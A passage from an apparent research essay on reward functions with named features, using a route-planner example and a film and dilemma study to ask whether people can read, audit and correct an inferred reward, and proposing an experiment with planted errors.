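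Asking about the other two routes makes things worse. The traveller prefers the motorway because it is safer. Under the planner's scores, with β = 5, a cautious traveller would make that choice only 11% of the time and a hurried one 89%. Starting from a uniform prior, the three hypotheses get probabilities of 0.07, 0.33 and 0.59. The planner now describes the traveller as hurried. If the traveller changes the weights back to (0.8, 0.2), the planner recommends the narrow lane again. No weights can fix this, because both features depend only on speed.

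Defenders of named features can reply that this error is still easier to find than one in a model without named features. If the planner displays "safety 0.8" beside a lane with blind bends, the traveller can see which part is wrong. A designer can sort the routes by safety score, notice the motorway near the bottom, and retrain that one feature. With a neural reward model, they would see only the overall scores, 0.68 for the lane and 0.26 for the motorway.

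This reply is convincing for a system that shows the feature scores of particular routes, but much weaker for one that shows only weights, which look right in this example. Somebody also has to look at a route that is safe but slow, or fast but unsafe, and the reassuring name may discourage people from doing so. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) warns that its methods for inspecting learned rewards could give "a false sense of security" because they can reveal problems but aren't guaranteed to.

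Researchers have done little to check labels against human judgment. For their weights-to-words method, Wojtowicz and colleagues compared each feature's direction in embedding space with the direction from its lowest-scoring to its highest-scoring options. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.72 to 0.83 for moral dilemmas and 0.56 to 0.70 for films. However, the language model's judgments determine both directions, so the two will still be similar if it mistakes gloomy lighting for suspense. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check the features against an independent classification.

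Their interface may also misstate how strongly someone feels. After someone picks one of two films, it may display "You love action intensity", with a verb whose strength depends on how much the two films differ in action compared with other pairs. Someone who chose the film for its humour and barely noticed the action can therefore see the same statement as an action enthusiast. They can correct it, but only if they realise that "love" is a guess about them and not a fact about the film.

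### Approval without accuracy

People did like the corrected results. In the study by Wojtowicz and colleagues, each participant who had edited statements saw two summaries of their preferences after the 20 choices. One came from a model that used the edits and the other from a model that didn't. Each summary listed the five features with the highest weights and the five with the lowest. Participants rated which summary they preferred on a six-point scale. They also rated one prediction from each model. Where possible, the study used pairs of options on which the models disagreed.

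| Domain and type of edit | Preference for the summary with edits | Higher rating for the prediction with edits |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, choose a level | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films, affirm or remove | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films, choose a level | +1.37 | +0.52 |

All eight results are positive and statistically significant. But affirming and removing statements about films, which produced one of the strongest preferences, did not improve accuracy. The change was +0.1 points at the settings that generated the summaries and −0.7 at the tuned settings. The reported effect size implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to +0.7 points for the second figure, which is consistent with no harm but makes a large benefit unlikely.

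This is good evidence that approval can't replace a test of accuracy. A company that asked its users "Does this describe you?" could get an enthusiastic yes for a change that didn't improve its predictions of their choices. QuickLAP's understandability ratings have a similar limit, since they measured whether drivers felt understood.

Part of the preference may come from people recognising their own edits. Someone who has just removed "You like suspense" will prefer the summary that reflects this change. The experiment had no condition in which participants saw a summary based on another person's edits, so it can't separate the effect of recognition from the effect of a better description.

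But the summaries may also have been better in ways that predicting choices doesn't measure. A person may pick action films when tired but want to watch more documentaries. An edit that records this wish makes the summary more faithful to what they want but less accurate about what they will pick tonight. Two sets of weights can also predict the same choices but imply different reasons for them, and people may care about the reasons. A system that acts for someone, rather than predicts their choices, might do well to follow the edits.

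The results also don't show that people can't correct a reward function, since the same affirm-or-remove edits improved accuracy on dilemmas. Without a list of true errors to compare the edits with, the researchers couldn't measure how many mistakes participants noticed or how many correct statements they removed.

### Planting errors

An experiment with known errors would directly measure whether people can read, check and correct an inferred reward. Researchers would first estimate each participant's reward function as accurately as they could from a long series of choices. They would then introduce errors into some copies and ask the participant to decide which copies are faulty, say what is wrong and repair them. At least three kinds of error matter: a wrong weight, a feature whose name doesn't match what it measures, and a missing feature.

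Different groups would see different displays:

| Display | What a good result would show |
|---|---|
| Recommended routes only | People can find errors from behaviour, without names |
| Routes and a single score, as from a neural reward model | Scores help even without reasons |
| Named weights | Reading the list is enough |
| Named weights and each route's feature scores | People can also detect wrong labels |

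Some copies must be sound, because a participant could catch every error by calling every copy faulty. Suppose a participant flags eight of ten damaged copies but also six of ten sound ones. The 80% detection rate is only 20 points above the 60% false alarm rate. The routes also need to include cases like the motorway and the narrow lane, where a wrong label has visible consequences. The final measure should be how good the recommended routes are after the repair, since a participant can notice an error and still fix the wrong part.

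Parts of this test already exist. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposes ways to assess how well people understand a reward function, and an experiment comparing many kinds of explanation in domains of varying complexity. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a user study of repair with a real robot arm. Participants gave new demonstrations after different kinds of request, including one in which the robot first acted on its current reward function. The researchers then trained a reward function on each person's demonstrations and measured how well the resulting trajectories scored under the true reward. This tests whether an explanation leads to a better repair, regardless of what people think of the explanation.

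If reading named weights helped people find errors no more than watching the recommended routes did, auditing would give designers little reason to restrict themselves to a fixed list of features. If people easily found wrong weights but missed wrong labels, designers could leave the weights to users but would have to check the features on cases chosen to expose a mismatch between a feature and its label.
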